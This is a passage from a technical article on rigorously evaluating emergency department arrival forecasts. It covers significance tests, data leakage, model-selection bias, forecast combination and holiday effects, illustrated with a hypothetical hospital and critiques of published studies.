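where $\bar d$ is the average difference. The term $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between nearby days to the ordinary variance of $d_t$. When the differences are positively correlated, $\hat\sigma$ is larger and the evidence is weaker. If the two models are equally accurate, a DM value beyond ±1.96 should occur about 5% of the time.

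Short tests need a further correction. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon. For forecasts seven days ahead, this reduces the statistic by about 22% in a 30-day test, but by only 0.2% over 2,835 days.

Huang and colleagues compared XGBoost with each of the other models. Negative values favour XGBoost.

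| XGBoost compared with | Difference in MAE (patients) | DM statistic | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 0.01 | 0.07 | .94 |
| LightGBM | −0.03 | −0.52 | .60 |
| ARIMA | −0.93 | −6.09 | < .001 |
| LSTM | −2.40 | −6.96 | < .001 |

The paper does not specify the penalty, but it was probably the absolute error. The result for SARIMA is slightly positive, and SARIMA had the lower MAE, while XGBoost had the lower RMSE.

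On that reading, the table also gives indirect evidence that the days are not independent. Dividing the LSTM's difference of 2.40 by 6.96 gives a standard error of about 0.34. If the days were independent, the standard error would be at most about 0.25, unless the two models tended to do badly on different days. The larger figure means that, for this comparison, the 2,835 days were equivalent to at most about 1,500 independent ones, roughly what a lag-one correlation of 0.3 would imply. SARIMA's own errors may be less persistent, since the LSTM did particularly badly when volumes changed abruptly.

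The same arithmetic gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.2 patients a day for XGBoost's lead over ARIMA, so the lead is statistically clear, but it may be too small for a manager to change a rota.

A non-significant result does not show that two models are equally good, especially after a short test. Sas, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations*, compared SARIMA with Prophet, a model that adds together a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. The test covered 30 days at a hospital in Craiova, Romania. SARIMA had an RMSE of 22.59 against Prophet's 23.54, with a DM statistic of −0.567 and a P value of .575. Those figures imply that Prophet's true mean squared error could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% lower than SARIMA's to 40% higher.

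One week also decided which model came first. Prophet had the lower RMSE in three of the four test windows, but SARIMA was ahead overall because it did better in the window containing Easter, when both models made their largest errors.

The test can also fail when the differences are strongly correlated over time. Coroneo and Iacone show that as this correlation increases, the test first misses real differences and then, beyond a certain point, finds differences that do not exist. Naive baselines can cause such correlation. A baseline that forecasts the yearly average every day may be too low for most of the winter and too high for most of the summer, so its errors stay correlated for months. A poor baseline can then be harder to beat convincingly than a good one. Coroneo and Iacone recommend using a unit root test to check the differences for very strong persistence before relying on the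 result.

### Whether a narrow interval means stable accuracy

Huang and colleagues write that their narrow intervals "indicate stable forecasting performance throughout this period". The intervals cannot show this, because the formula that reproduces them doesn't use the order of the days. SARIMA missed by more than 20 patients on 9.7% of days, or about 275 of 2,835. The MAE, the RMSE and the published interval would be the same whether those days were spread evenly over the study or concentrated in three winters.

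The paper's own plots are also evidence against this reading. Huang and colleagues report that every model's errors grew when patient volumes fluctuated sharply. SARIMA, XGBoost and LightGBM were less affected than the other two, so they may well have been the steadier models, but the width of the intervals isn't evidence of that.

The interval also describes a long-run average, but a manager staffs one week at a time. Even if SARIMA's daily errors were independent, the average error for a single week would typically range from about 3 to 16 patients. Any dependence between days in the week would widen that range.

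Next winter is harder still to judge. Huang and colleagues' records cover eight complete winters, but the first fitting window uses up the winter of 2017–18, leaving seven for testing. *Past Flu Season Severity Assessments*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five influenza seasons since 2003 as low in severity, 12 as moderate and four as high. According to CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary*, 2024–25 was the first high-severity season since 2017–18, so the test includes only one such season by the national ratings. It also includes 2020–21, when influenza was so rare that CDC left the season out when setting its severity thresholds.

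A shorter test can easily miss a severe season. If such seasons occur at random in four years out of 21, a three-winter test has about a 53% chance of containing none.

One way to allow for differences between years is to treat each year as a single observation. Suppose Eastbrook's model has an MAE of 11 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Treating the days as independent gives an overall MAE of 12 with an interval of about ±0.5. To predict the MAE in 2026 from the three yearly figures, the analyst can use

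$$\bar x\pm t\,s_y\sqrt{1+\frac1m},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the yearly MAEs, $s_y$ is their standard deviation, $m$ is the number of years, and $t$ is a multiplier that is large when there are few years. Here $s_y=1$, $m=3$ and $t=4.30$, so the prediction is 12 ± 5.0. Seven years with the same spread would narrow it to ±2.6.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that the yearly figures follow a bell curve and that 2026 will resemble the other years. But if a manager asks how large the errors might be next year, ±5.0 is a more realistic answer than ±0.5.

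### Errors by year, season and peak day

A breakdown by year and season would let readers check whether a model's accuracy was stable. Eastbrook's results might look like this, with winter meaning January, February and December:

| Test year | Model's MAE | Baseline's MAE | Model's MAE in winter | Model's MAE in other months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 15.5 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 15.8 | 14 | 11.3 |
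| 2025 | 13 | 16.7 | 19 | 11.0 |

The yearly MAE suggests that the model is slowly getting worse. The last two columns show that most of the increase in error comes from the winters, so the winters are the first place to look. The baseline also got worse, and the model's lead over it stayed between 3.7 and 4.5 patients. Applying the prediction formula to that lead gives 4.0 ± 2.2 patients for 2026. In this example, the records are much better evidence that the model will beat the baseline next year than of how large its errors will be.

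An error averaged over the whole record may not describe any period well. *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* reports an average MAPE across four emergency departments of 3.88% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.21% in the 25 months during it and 6.45% in the 14 months after. Weighted by number of months, these errors average about 9%, more than twice the error before the pandemic and well below the error during it.

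Breaking the results down leaves fewer days in each group, so a single event can dominate a group's result. In *Daily surgery caseload prediction*, the average error for planned operations in April was 23%, mainly because of one day with 24 operations instead of the usual 54 or so. The report should therefore give the number of days and separate years behind each figure. A test may also miss some seasons. *Forecasting Daily Volume and Acuity of Patients in the Emergency Department*, which used one Brazilian hospital, acknowledges that its test covered only 25 days of summer and the first part of winter.

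Peak days need separate figures because a bad forecast on those days can leave the department short of staff. At Eastbrook, the busiest tenth of the test period would be about 109 days. For those days, the analyst could report the MAE, the average signed error, and how often the forecast was more than 20 patients too low.

Judging forecasters only on days with extreme actual counts rewards those who always predict extremes, a problem described in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If Eastbrook's analyst added 20 patients to every forecast, the results on the busiest days would probably improve, but the hospital would be overstaffed for most of the year. The analyst should therefore also group days by forecast. If the model predicted more than 230 arrivals on 40 days and only 15 were that busy, managers would know how often they might call in extra staff unnecessarily.

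## Information leaks and repeated model selection

A confidence interval allows for chance in a forecaster's errors, but it cannot correct an MAE that is too low because the backtest used information from the future, or because the analyst tried many models and reported the one whose error happened to be lowest. Both mistakes are easy to make by accident, and readers cannot detect either from the final accuracy figure.

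### Shuffled and overlapping data

Shuffled splits let a model learn from the days on either side of the one it is forecasting. A related leak can occur even when the analyst keeps the days in order. An LSTM learns from windows that each pair, say, ten days of counts with the next day's count. If Eastbrook's analyst cuts the whole record into windows, holds out March 2023 for testing and trains on everything before and after it, the training windows for early April will contain late-March counts as inputs, so part of the test data will have entered the training data.

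Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this effect on 1,462 days of temperature records. They trained an LSTM on windows built before the data was split, and again on windows built separately within each part. With a single split in time order, building the windows first lowered the RMSE of one-day-ahead forecasts by only 0.16%. With ten-fold cross-validation on consecutive blocks, it lowered the RMSE by 3.7% one day ahead and 20.5% three days ahead.

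The contrast is expected because a time-ordered split puts no training window after the test period. The exact percentages are less dependable because they come from one series, and results varied widely between some of the repeated runs.

### Averages, scaling and filled gaps

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing, decomposing or normalising a whole series before dividing it also leaks information. For example, a seven-day moving average centred on Sunday covers Thursday to the following Wednesday. If Eastbrook's analyst uses it in a forecast made on Sunday night, it already includes the counts for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. An outbreak that adds 35 patients on each of those days raises the average by 15, although nobody had those counts on Sunday. An average of the seven days ending on Sunday avoids the problem.

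Scaling usually leaks less information. Neural networks often need inputs on a common scale, such as 0 for the lowest count and 1 for the highest. If Eastbrook's busiest day was in December 2025, scaling the whole record at once puts some information about that peak into a model fitted in 2023. Alenezi and colleagues avoided this by fitting the scaler for their neural network on the training data alone.

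Filling gaps can do more damage. Suppose a computer failure wipes out the count for Sunday 5 March 2023, and the analyst replaces it with the average of Saturday's and Monday's counts. A forecast made that Sunday night then has half of Monday's count among its inputs. The previous Sunday's count would be a safer substitute. The analyst should repeat every step of the data preparation at each forecast origin, using only the records up to that point.

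### Records that change after the event

Hospital staff may register patients late, merge duplicate records or correct arrival times. Suppose Eastbrook's system shows 188 arrivals for Sunday at 7 a.m. on Monday, and the corrected count is 200 by Friday. If the database keeps only the corrected figure, a backtest will start from 200, when the real forecast would have started from 188. A model fitted to corrected counts may forecast too low in daily use because its latest input is always incomplete.

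Electricity forecasters have a similar problem, which Alfalah (2026) audited in *The Hidden Look-Ahead* using the timestamps of 128,656 archived forecasts for Great Britain. The archive labels each forecast by the time its weather model started, but customers receive it hours later. Alfalah tested selecting the latest forecast labelled before an electricity auction closes. At one of the two auctions, for six of the ten weather-model configurations, the selected forecast was not yet available to anyone on more than 99% of days.

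For one American weather model, the share was 0.6% in winter and 99.8% in summer. Its morning forecast typically arrived at about 09:36 UTC. The auction closed at 09:50 British time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter but 08:50 UTC in summer. A hospital that stores times in UTC and holds its bed meeting at 7 a.m. local time could make the same mistake.

These leaks did not always improve the results. The forecasts that were not yet available ranged from 9% less accurate to 24% more accurate than the ones traders could have used. Because the effect varies, there is no standard correction, and an analyst who finds a leak has to rerun the backtest without it.

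The best protection is to save a copy of the inputs whenever the forecaster runs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for historical data as they stood at the time, including revisions. If a hospital has not kept the early versions, it can restrict the backtest to records old enough to be final, though this leaves out some recent information that staff would have had. The same caution applies to weather data, because on the day of the forecast a hospital has only a prediction of next week's temperature.

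### Lags shorter than the horizon

Many models use lags, which are counts from a fixed number of days before the target day. If Eastbrook forecasts the next seven days on a Saturday night, some of those counts do not exist yet:

| Target day | 1-day lag | 3-day lag | 7-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday (1 day ahead) | Known | Known | Known |
| Monday and Tuesday (2–3 days ahead) | Unknown | Known | Known |
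| Wednesday to Saturday (4–7 days ahead) | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

The analyst can fill the gaps with the model's own forecasts:

1. Forecast Sunday, using Saturday's actual count as the 1-day lag.
2. Forecast Monday, using the forecast for Sunday as the 1-day lag.
3. Continue to the following Saturday, whose 1-day lag is the forecast for Friday.

When a model uses the previous day's count to forecast a week ahead, validation needs to replace counts that would not yet be available with the model's own forecasts, including in any running averages. An error on Sunday can then affect the whole week, as it would in real use. If the analyst uses the real counts from the archive instead, all seven forecasts are really one-day-ahead forecasts. Another option is to fit a separate model for each horizon and give it only lags at least as long as that horizon.

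Huang and colleagues used lags of 1 and 3 days in a seven-day forecast but do not explain how they filled those lags for the later days. They say they calculated the running averages and similar inputs from "only prior information", which could mean information from before the forecast was made or merely from before the target day.

If XGBoost and LightGBM were given real counts for the missing days, their reported results are too good. SARIMA probably doesn't have this leak, because standard software for it fills in those days with its own forecasts. The paper's main practical finding is that SARIMA does as well as machine learning, so a leak would mean the paper understates how well SARIMA compares.

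Vollmer and colleagues also list the previous day's attendance as an input and do not describe how they handled it in forecasts three and seven days ahead. Their results give some reassurance that these longer forecasts did not use the real count. At St Mary's, the MAE of one version of their linear model rose from 14.34 patients one day ahead to 15.13 seven days ahead. If every forecast had used the real previous-day count, the two figures should have been almost the same.

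A model can also be free of leaks and still not forecast as far ahead as a manager needs. Alenezi and colleagues used a program to check that all 183 of their inputs came from before the target hour. But these include the counts from the three preceding hours, so the test measures forecasts one hour ahead and does not show how well the model would forecast tomorrow's evening shift. Hewamalage and colleagues give a similar example of a "one-day-ahead" model that needs totals for the whole of today, so it cannot run until midnight. Staff who work from nine to five would first see the forecast on the day it is for.

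### Pretrained models

Models that come already trained, such as TimesFM, bring a leak that the hospital cannot find in its own data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unintentionally included three datasets that developers had used to train TimesFM and two other models. On those datasets, the reported advantage over the best models without this head start was 47% to 184% in mean squared error. On other datasets, the best pretrained model's advantage was only 0.3% to 14%. (The paper describes the larger figures as reductions in error, but a reduction cannot exceed 100%, so they are probably relative to the smaller error.)

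Hospital counts are usually private, so a model's training data is less likely to include them directly. But a model trained on public data up to 2024 may have learned the course of the pandemic or of a past influenza season, which would make a backtest on those years too easy. Removing suspicious inputs does not help, because the information is in the model.

*TSFMAudit* (2026) presents a check for such overlap. On 50 datasets too recent for the models to have trained on, it correctly found no leak in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. False alarms are therefore rare, but this result doesn't measure how many real leaks the check catches. A hospital can avoid needing the check by testing only on days after the model's release.

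### Picking the best model on the test period

Even a backtest without leaks gives too low an error if the analyst uses it to choose the model. Suppose Eastbrook's analyst tests 20 models that are all equally good, with a true long-run MAE of 12 patients. Over three test years, each measured MAE will differ from 12 by chance, typically by about 0.3 patients (the standard error). If these differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.56 patients, below 12. The analyst will then report an MAE of about 11.44 for a model whose true MAE is 12.

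In practice the models' results are correlated, because an outbreak that one model misses will usually catch the others out too. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the expected gap is

$$c_k\times SE\times\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error and $c_k$ depends on the number of models, $k$.

| Models tried | $c_k$ | Gap if $\rho=0$ | Gap if $\rho=0.5$ | Gap if $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
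| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

These gaps are much smaller than the 4 patients by which Eastbrook's model beats its baseline, but much larger than the differences between good models, such as the 0.04 patients that separate Huang and colleagues' top three. With a three-year test, selection is therefore unlikely to make a useless forecaster look useful, but it can easily affect which model ranks first. Selection distorts the results of a short test much more. Over 30 days, the standard error would be about 1.7 patients, and the best of 20 models with independent results would look about 3 patients better than it is.

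The calculation assumes equally good models, which is close to the worst case. If one model is clearly better than the rest, it will have the lowest measured MAE regardless of chance, and that MAE will be nearly unbiased.

### Other choices that have the same effect

An analyst who tests only one type of model can still use the test results to make many choices. Four sets of inputs, three training windows and three outlier rules give 36 versions, though the analyst may remember this as trying one model. If all 36 are equally good and their results are independent, the one that scores best will look about 0.64 patients better than it is. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, the gap will be about 0.20 patients.

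Outlier rules can also change which days are scored. Suppose Eastbrook's model missed by 50 patients on each of ten days during a norovirus outbreak. Dropping those days as "unusual" from a test of 1,092 days lowers the MAE from 12 to about 11.65, although the hospital still had to treat the patients. An analyst can reasonably remove unusual days from the fitting data if the rule uses only information available at the time, but should leave the test days unchanged.

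Alenezi and colleagues, for example, report that extending the daily lags from 7 days to 30 lowered the MAE of their ridge regression, a form of linear regression, from 3.88 to 3.75 patients an hour, and they cite this to justify the longer period. The 3.75 comes from the final 14-day test. If they chose 30 days because of this comparison, they used the test to select the model as well as to evaluate it. The difference of 0.13 is also well within the uncertainty of the 3.75 result, which has a 95% interval of 3.46 to 4.05.

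Vollmer and colleagues separated tuning from testing more carefully, using a two-year validation period to choose hyperparameters. But they reported many combinations of algorithm, tuning rule and refitting interval on the same final 730 days. For forecasts one day ahead, they reported 59 results for each hospital, excluding combined models. Picking the model with the lowest error from these results would mean selecting it on the test period, even though each model was tuned soundly.

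### Tuning inside each training window

The most direct remedy is to make the choice of model part of the backtest. At each forecast origin, Eastbrook's analyst could:

1. Take the training window and set aside its last 13 weeks for tuning.
2. Fit every candidate to the earlier part and score its forecasts for those 13 weeks.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest error.
4. Refit it on the whole training window.
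5. Forecast the next seven days and store the errors.

The stored errors and the final MAE measure the whole procedure of choosing a model and then forecasting with it, including any bad choices. They don't measure any one model, because the winner may change from one origin to the next. A hospital usually needs to know how well the whole procedure works, since it will have to choose again when it updates the forecaster.

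This procedure takes more computing time because, with 20 candidates and 156 origins, the analyst needs at least 3,276 fits. A 13-week tuning period may also favour the wrong model, for example when the analyst uses autumn data to choose a model for winter. A longer period reduces this risk but leaves less data for the first fit.

Huang and colleagues tuned only once, on the earliest records. This takes less computation than tuning repeatedly and keeps the test data out of the tuning, but the settings may be out of date several years later.

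Alenezi and colleagues also tuned their main models inside the training period, with 100 trials for each. For their extra check on September, October and November 2024, they refitted the models for each month but reused settings tuned on data up to 16 November, so most of the days in that check had already influenced the settings. This leak probably has little effect on ridge regression, which has only one setting to tune.

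### A final period and a written plan

Temporal validation is a simpler protection if Eastbrook's analyst keeps the 2025 data untouched until the procedure is finished, runs the procedure on them once and reports the result whatever it is. If the analyst then changes the model because the result is disappointing, 2025 becomes tuning data, and only a later period can serve as the final test.

One year is also a small sample. Its standard error would be nearly 0.5 patients even if the daily errors were independent, and it contains only one January-to-March influenza peak. An analyst who remembers a severe outbreak in February 2025 may also choose a model that copes well with outbreaks, even without opening the 2025 file.

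Before seeing any test results, the analyst should write a plan that fixes the target, horizon, inputs, candidate models, training window, outlier rule, baseline and main error measure. This limits the freedom to choose options because they score well on the test data. The analyst can change the plan later, but the report should list the changes and also give the result under the original plan. A plan does not detect leaks, and if the analyst already knew the data well, a dated plan is only weak evidence that the data did not influence the choices.

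### White's reality check

Sometimes the analyst has already tried many models on the same test period, and no fresh data exist. The reality check, a test devised by the econometrician Halbert White, asks whether the best of them beats a baseline by more than luck would explain. For model $k$, let $\bar d_k$ be the baseline's MAE minus the model's MAE over $n$ days. The test statistic is the largest lead:

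$$V=\max_k\sqrt n\,\bar d_k.$$

The analyst then works out how large $V$ would be if no model were really better than the baseline:

1. Draw blocks of days at random, as in a block bootstrap, using the same days for every model.
2. Calculate each model's lead on the resampled days, $\bar d_k^*$, and subtract its original lead, $\bar d_k$.
3. Record the largest of these differences, multiplied by $\sqrt n$.
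4. Repeat several thousand times, and find the share of recorded values at least as large as $V$.

That share is the P value. Suppose the best of 20 models beats Eastbrook's existing regression by 0.5 patients a day. An ordinary test of that model alone might give a P value of .03, while the reality check might give .20, because the best of 20 models would often lead by that much through luck. The reality check also accounts for the correlation between the models, because it uses the same days for all of them.

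The check works only if the analyst includes every model tried, even the abandoned ones. Adding many very poor models can make a good one harder to detect. A small P value shows that at least one model beats the baseline, which is easy if the baseline is weak. It does not give a corrected MAE for the best-performing model.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

Averaging the forecasts of several models avoids having to pick a winner. It can also improve accuracy, because some of their errors cancel out. If $k$ models have unbiased errors, the same RMSE and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the average forecast has

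$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{average}}=\text{RMSE}\times\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

Averaging five models that each have an RMSE of 15, and whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, would give an RMSE of about 13.7. At a correlation of 0.95 it would be 14.7, so averaging similar models brings little benefit. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share, such as a missed outbreak. If the analyst decides which models to include after looking at the test results, the selection problem returns.

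Vollmer and colleagues combined their models by stacking, which learns a weight for each model from its forecasts in cross-validation. They conclude that stacked forecasts are "more robust and accurate than any single model". Their figures do not support the claim about accuracy, because the best stack had a higher MAE than the best single model at both hospitals (14.51 versus 14.27 at St Mary's, and 10.60 versus 10.46 at Charing Cross).

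But the winning single models could be identified only after the test. In a 730-day test with errors of this size, the top scorer among 20 equally good models with a correlation of 0.9 would appear to lead by about 0.24 patients, which is the size of the gap at St Mary's. The stack may therefore have been as good as the winner, and the hospital could have adopted it without knowing which single model would win.

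In *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, Guo, Loh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on Singapore's national data. They forecast weekly emergency admissions for 16 groups of diseases, 1 to 12 weeks ahead, with 16 single models and several ways of combining them. For each disease group and horizon, they compared four simple combinations with each of the 16 single models, making 64 comparisons. The combinations were significantly better in 53% to 86% of them.

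One of the four schemes did much better than the rest, and its printed formula contains a leak. The scheme weights each model in inverse proportion to its latest squared error. As Guo and colleagues write the formula, that error is the one for the week being forecast, which nobody can know until the week is over. The formula therefore in effect uses the actual admissions to pick the better model. Suppose two models forecast 200 and 230 admissions, and the actual number is 228. The squared errors are 784 and 4, so the second model gets 99.5% of the weight and the combined forecast is almost exactly 230.

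Guo and colleagues suggest that this scheme did best because it depends less on the models' older errors. If their code follows the printed formula, the leak is a simpler explanation. A usable version would take the latest error known when the forecast is made. For a forecast 12 weeks ahead, that error comes from a forecast issued 12 weeks earlier.

The plain average and the median of the 16 forecasts use no weights based on past errors, so this leak does not affect them. Even if the leaking scheme won all 16 of its comparisons in each set of 64, the other three schemes would still have won between 38% and 81% of theirs, depending on the set. Averaging therefore probably helps, though less than the headline figures indicate. Some of the 16 single models were also poor and easy to beat. It would be more useful to a hospital to compare the plain average with the single model that had done best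 before the test began, but Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison.

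## Holidays and weather as local patterns

Even without leaks or repeated selection, a model can fit patterns in one hospital's records that will not hold later or at another hospital. Suppose Eastbrook's records show fewer arrivals on Christmas Day, more on 13 March, and more whenever the football club next door plays at home. The Christmas drop has an obvious cause and will probably recur. The 13 March rise may come from a coach crash in one year and a norovirus outbreak in another, so next year's 13 March will probably be ordinary. The match-day rise should last as long as the club plays there, but it will not help predict arrivals at Westbrook, which has no stadium.

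Eastbrook's forecaster should include the Christmas and match-day effects and ignore the 13 March rise. Tests on later years at Eastbrook can help the analyst distinguish real local effects from accidental patterns, which usually disappear. A test at Westbrook wouldn't distinguish the match-day effect from the 13 March rise, because both would be missing there.

Holidays are hard to judge because they are rare. Five years of records contain about 260 Mondays but only five Christmases.

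### Holiday indicators

The usual way to include a holiday is with an indicator, an input that equals 1 on the holiday and 0 on every other day. If people put off going to hospital until the holiday is over, the next day needs its own indicator, and the day before may need one too:

$$\hat y_t=b_t+\beta_{\text{before}}H_{t+1}+\beta_{\text{on}}H_t+\beta_{\text{after}}H_{t-1}$$

Here $b_t$ is the forecast without any holiday terms, $H_t$ is 1 if day $t$ is a holiday, and each $\beta$ is an effect measured in number of patients.

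Tuominen, Lomio and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting daily emergency department arrivals using high-dimensional multivariate data*, estimated holiday effects at Tampere University Hospital in Finland, which had about 260 arrivals a day. In their most accurate model, a holiday lowered arrivals by 8.6 patients, while one neighbouring day, which the paper's notation suggests was the day after, had 19.1 more than otherwise expected. The other neighbouring day had 5.7 more, which was not clearly different from zero. A model with a single indicator for the holiday itself would have missed the 19.1-patient increase, the largest of the three effects.

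In Palma de Mallorca, Crisafulli and colleagues used five holiday indicators, one for each day from two days before the target date to two days after it. They also checked a standard software calendar against a list of local holidays and added the missing ones by hand. Their list includes 20 January, the feast of Palma's patron saint, which is an ordinary working day in Madrid.

The dates of some holidays change from year to year. Easter Sunday fell on 31 March in 2024 and 20 April in 2025, so a model that has only the month and the day of the year may place the 2025 Easter effect about three weeks too early. Islamic holidays move about 11 days earlier each year in the civil calendar. In Saudi Arabia, Eid al-Adha fell on 16 June in 2024 and 6 June in 2025. Counting days from the holiday itself is safer.

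Holidays with fixed dates fall on different weekdays from year to year. Eastbrook's five Christmases fell on a Saturday, a Sunday, a Monday, a Wednesday and a Thursday. Closing the local doctors' surgeries might affect demand more on a Monday than on a Sunday, when they would be closed anyway, but one Christmas on each of these days is too few to estimate separate effects.

Holidays can also distort later forecasts when a model uses past counts as inputs. Christmas Day and New Year's Day are a week apart. If arrivals on Christmas Day are 30 below normal and the model gives last week's count a weight of 0.4, its forecast for New Year's Day starts 12 patients too low. An indicator for New Year's Day would have to add 12 patients to bring the forecast up to a normal day's level, and a reader might wrongly conclude from the coefficient that the day is busy. The analyst can avoid this by replacing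 the holiday's count with the count expected on a normal day wherever the model uses it as an input.

### What five Christmases can show

In Huang and colleagues' study, XGBoost's daily errors had a standard deviation of about 12.6 patients. Suppose a department has errors of that size and records of five Christmases. If Christmas varies as much from year to year as ordinary days do, the 95% interval for its average effect is

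$$\pm1.96\times\frac{12.6}{\sqrt5}\approx\pm11\text{ patients}.$$

Demand at Christmas may well vary more or less than on other days. If the analyst must estimate that spread from only the five Christmases, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the interval would widen to about ±16. An estimated drop of 10 patients could then easily be due to chance, though a drop of 40 would still be clear.

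An indicator for a small effect can even make forecasts worse. Let $\delta$ be the true effect of the holiday, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the daily errors and $n$ the number of past occurrences. Without the indicator, the expected squared error on the holiday is $\sigma^2+\delta^2$. With it, the error is $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$, because the model has to estimate the effect from noisy days. The indicator therefore helps on average only if

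$$|\delta|>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With five Christmases, the effect has to exceed 5.6 patients. With one Christmas, as in a 365-day fitting window, it has to exceed 12.6.

The overall MAE is little help in deciding whether to keep the indicators. If they reduce the error by 5 patients on 3% of days, or about 11 days a year, the overall MAE falls by only 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 patients. In Huang and colleagues' study, the interval for SARIMA's MAE was ±0.31, even with every day treated as independent. A change of 0.15 can therefore neither confirm nor rule out the benefit, although an improvement of 5 patients may matter to whoever staffs the department on a bank holiday.

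### Eleven months of data in Madinah

The study of hourly arrivals in Madinah by Alenezi and colleagues illustrates how little a short record can reveal about holidays. Their data run from 1 January to 30 November 2024. These 335 days are shorter than both an Islamic year (354 or 355 days) and a civil year (365 or 366), so no annual holiday can occur twice. The data contain one Ramadan, one of each Eid festival and one Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, which many pilgrims combine with a visit to Madinah.

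The researchers used 183 inputs, of which 123 are past counts, 48 measure recent changes in the counts and 10 describe the time of day and date. Only two describe events, one marking the Friday–Saturday weekend and the other marking public holidays. Eid al-Fitr and Saudi National Day therefore share a single effect.

Removing the holiday and weekend indicators left the MAE of the ridge regression unchanged at 3.75 patients an hour. The test can't show whether holidays matter in Madinah, because it covered 17 to 30 November, which contained no official public holiday, so the holiday indicator was always zero. The weekend indicator largely repeats information that the model already gets from the day of the week.

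The extra tests on September, October and November add little evidence about the holiday effect, because the only official holiday in those months is National Day on 23 September. The model forecast that day using a holiday effect estimated from Founding Day in February and the two Eids, and the paper does not report a separate score for National Day.

The holiday indicator is among the 15 inputs with the largest coefficients in the ridge regression. But the researchers did not put this model's inputs on a common scale, so the size of each coefficient depends on its input's units, and the ranking favours indicators. A coefficient of 1 on an indicator changes the forecast by at most one patient, while a coefficient of 0.3 on a past count that varies by 20 can change it by six.

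A record this short also cannot separate seasonal effects from other changes. The test fortnight averaged 17.1 arrivals an hour, compared with 13.2 over the full 11 months. With only one November in the data, we cannot tell whether Novembers are usually busy, the department was growing or 2024 was unusual. Alenezi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture the effects of Hajj or winter respiratory illness.

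The study provides much stronger evidence about daily and weekly patterns, because each weekday occurs about 48 times. The ridge regression had 23% lower error than a baseline that repeated the count from the same hour a week earlier.

### Special events at a large British hospital

A longer record allows holidays to be modelled in more detail. *Anticipating special events in Emergency Department forecasting* (Rostami-Tabar and Ziel, 2022) uses daily attendances from January 2010 to March 2016 at one of the largest emergency departments in the United Kingdom. It divides events into those on a fixed date, such as Christmas, those on a moving date, such as Good Friday, and long periods, such as school holidays. Because the spring school holiday can fall before, around or after Easter, the paper splits it into the days before Good Friday, the four days of the Easter weekend, and the days after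 Easter Monday.

Their model has 1,035 possible coefficients, including two for every day of the year, one for a change on that day only and one for a change that lasts. To estimate so many coefficients from four years of data at a time, they used an elastic net, which penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to zero.

The study found fewer attendances on Christmas Eve and Christmas Day and a peak on 27 December. Attendances also fell slightly at Halloween and rose the next day. Most of the moving holidays had an estimated effect of zero. This is weak evidence that attendances are normal on those days, because the method tends to set small effects to zero and each holiday occurred only six or seven times in the record.

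The model also found effects on 11 dates without a named holiday. Attendances were higher on 13 March, 30 April, 11 July, 11 September, 28 September and 16 October, and lower on 30 May, 5 August, 20 August, 25 October and 20 December. The researchers link 28 September to freshers' week, when new university students arrive, but do not explain the other ten.

Chance could easily produce a list of 11 dates like this one. The model's RMSE one day ahead was about 23 patients, so a single date's average over six years has a standard error of about 9.5. If no date had any effect, a 5% test on each of 365 dates would still pick out about 18. The elastic net selects dates by a different rule, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

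Rostami-Tabar and Ziel advise managers to "trust the size effect of special events estimated by the model". That seems reasonable for the direction of the Christmas effect, but not for the exact size of any effect, and certainly not for 13 March. The model also uses the counts from the previous 28 days, so part of the estimated rise on 27 December or New Year's Day may only offset the low Christmas counts among those inputs.

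To measure the benefit for forecasting, they compared the full model with a version that had no date or event effects:

| Days ahead | MAE with date and event effects | MAE without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.34 | 18.53 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 19.37 | 20.04 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 20.09 | 21.17 | 1.08 |
| 28 | 20.65 | 23.93 | 3.28 |
| 42 | 20.51 | 25.54 | 5.03 |

The researchers conclude that special events matter most at long horizons. But the reduced model also lacks day-of-year coefficients, so it has no direct information about the season. Recent counts make up for this one day ahead but not six weeks ahead, where the reduced model does slightly worse than a naive forecast based on the distribution of all past counts (MAE 25.31). Much of the 5-patient difference probably comes from the ordinary seasonal pattern.

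The difference of 0.19 patients one day ahead is probably closer to the value of the special days themselves. If all of it came from 3% of days, it would be about 6 patients on each of those days. The test period, from January 2014 to March 2016, included only two Christmases.

### Weather and the time of year

Unlike holidays, weather provides data every day, but its effect is hard to isolate because it follows the seasons, as do influenza, school terms and tourism. A model may link higher temperatures to more arrivals when the real cause is summer tourism.

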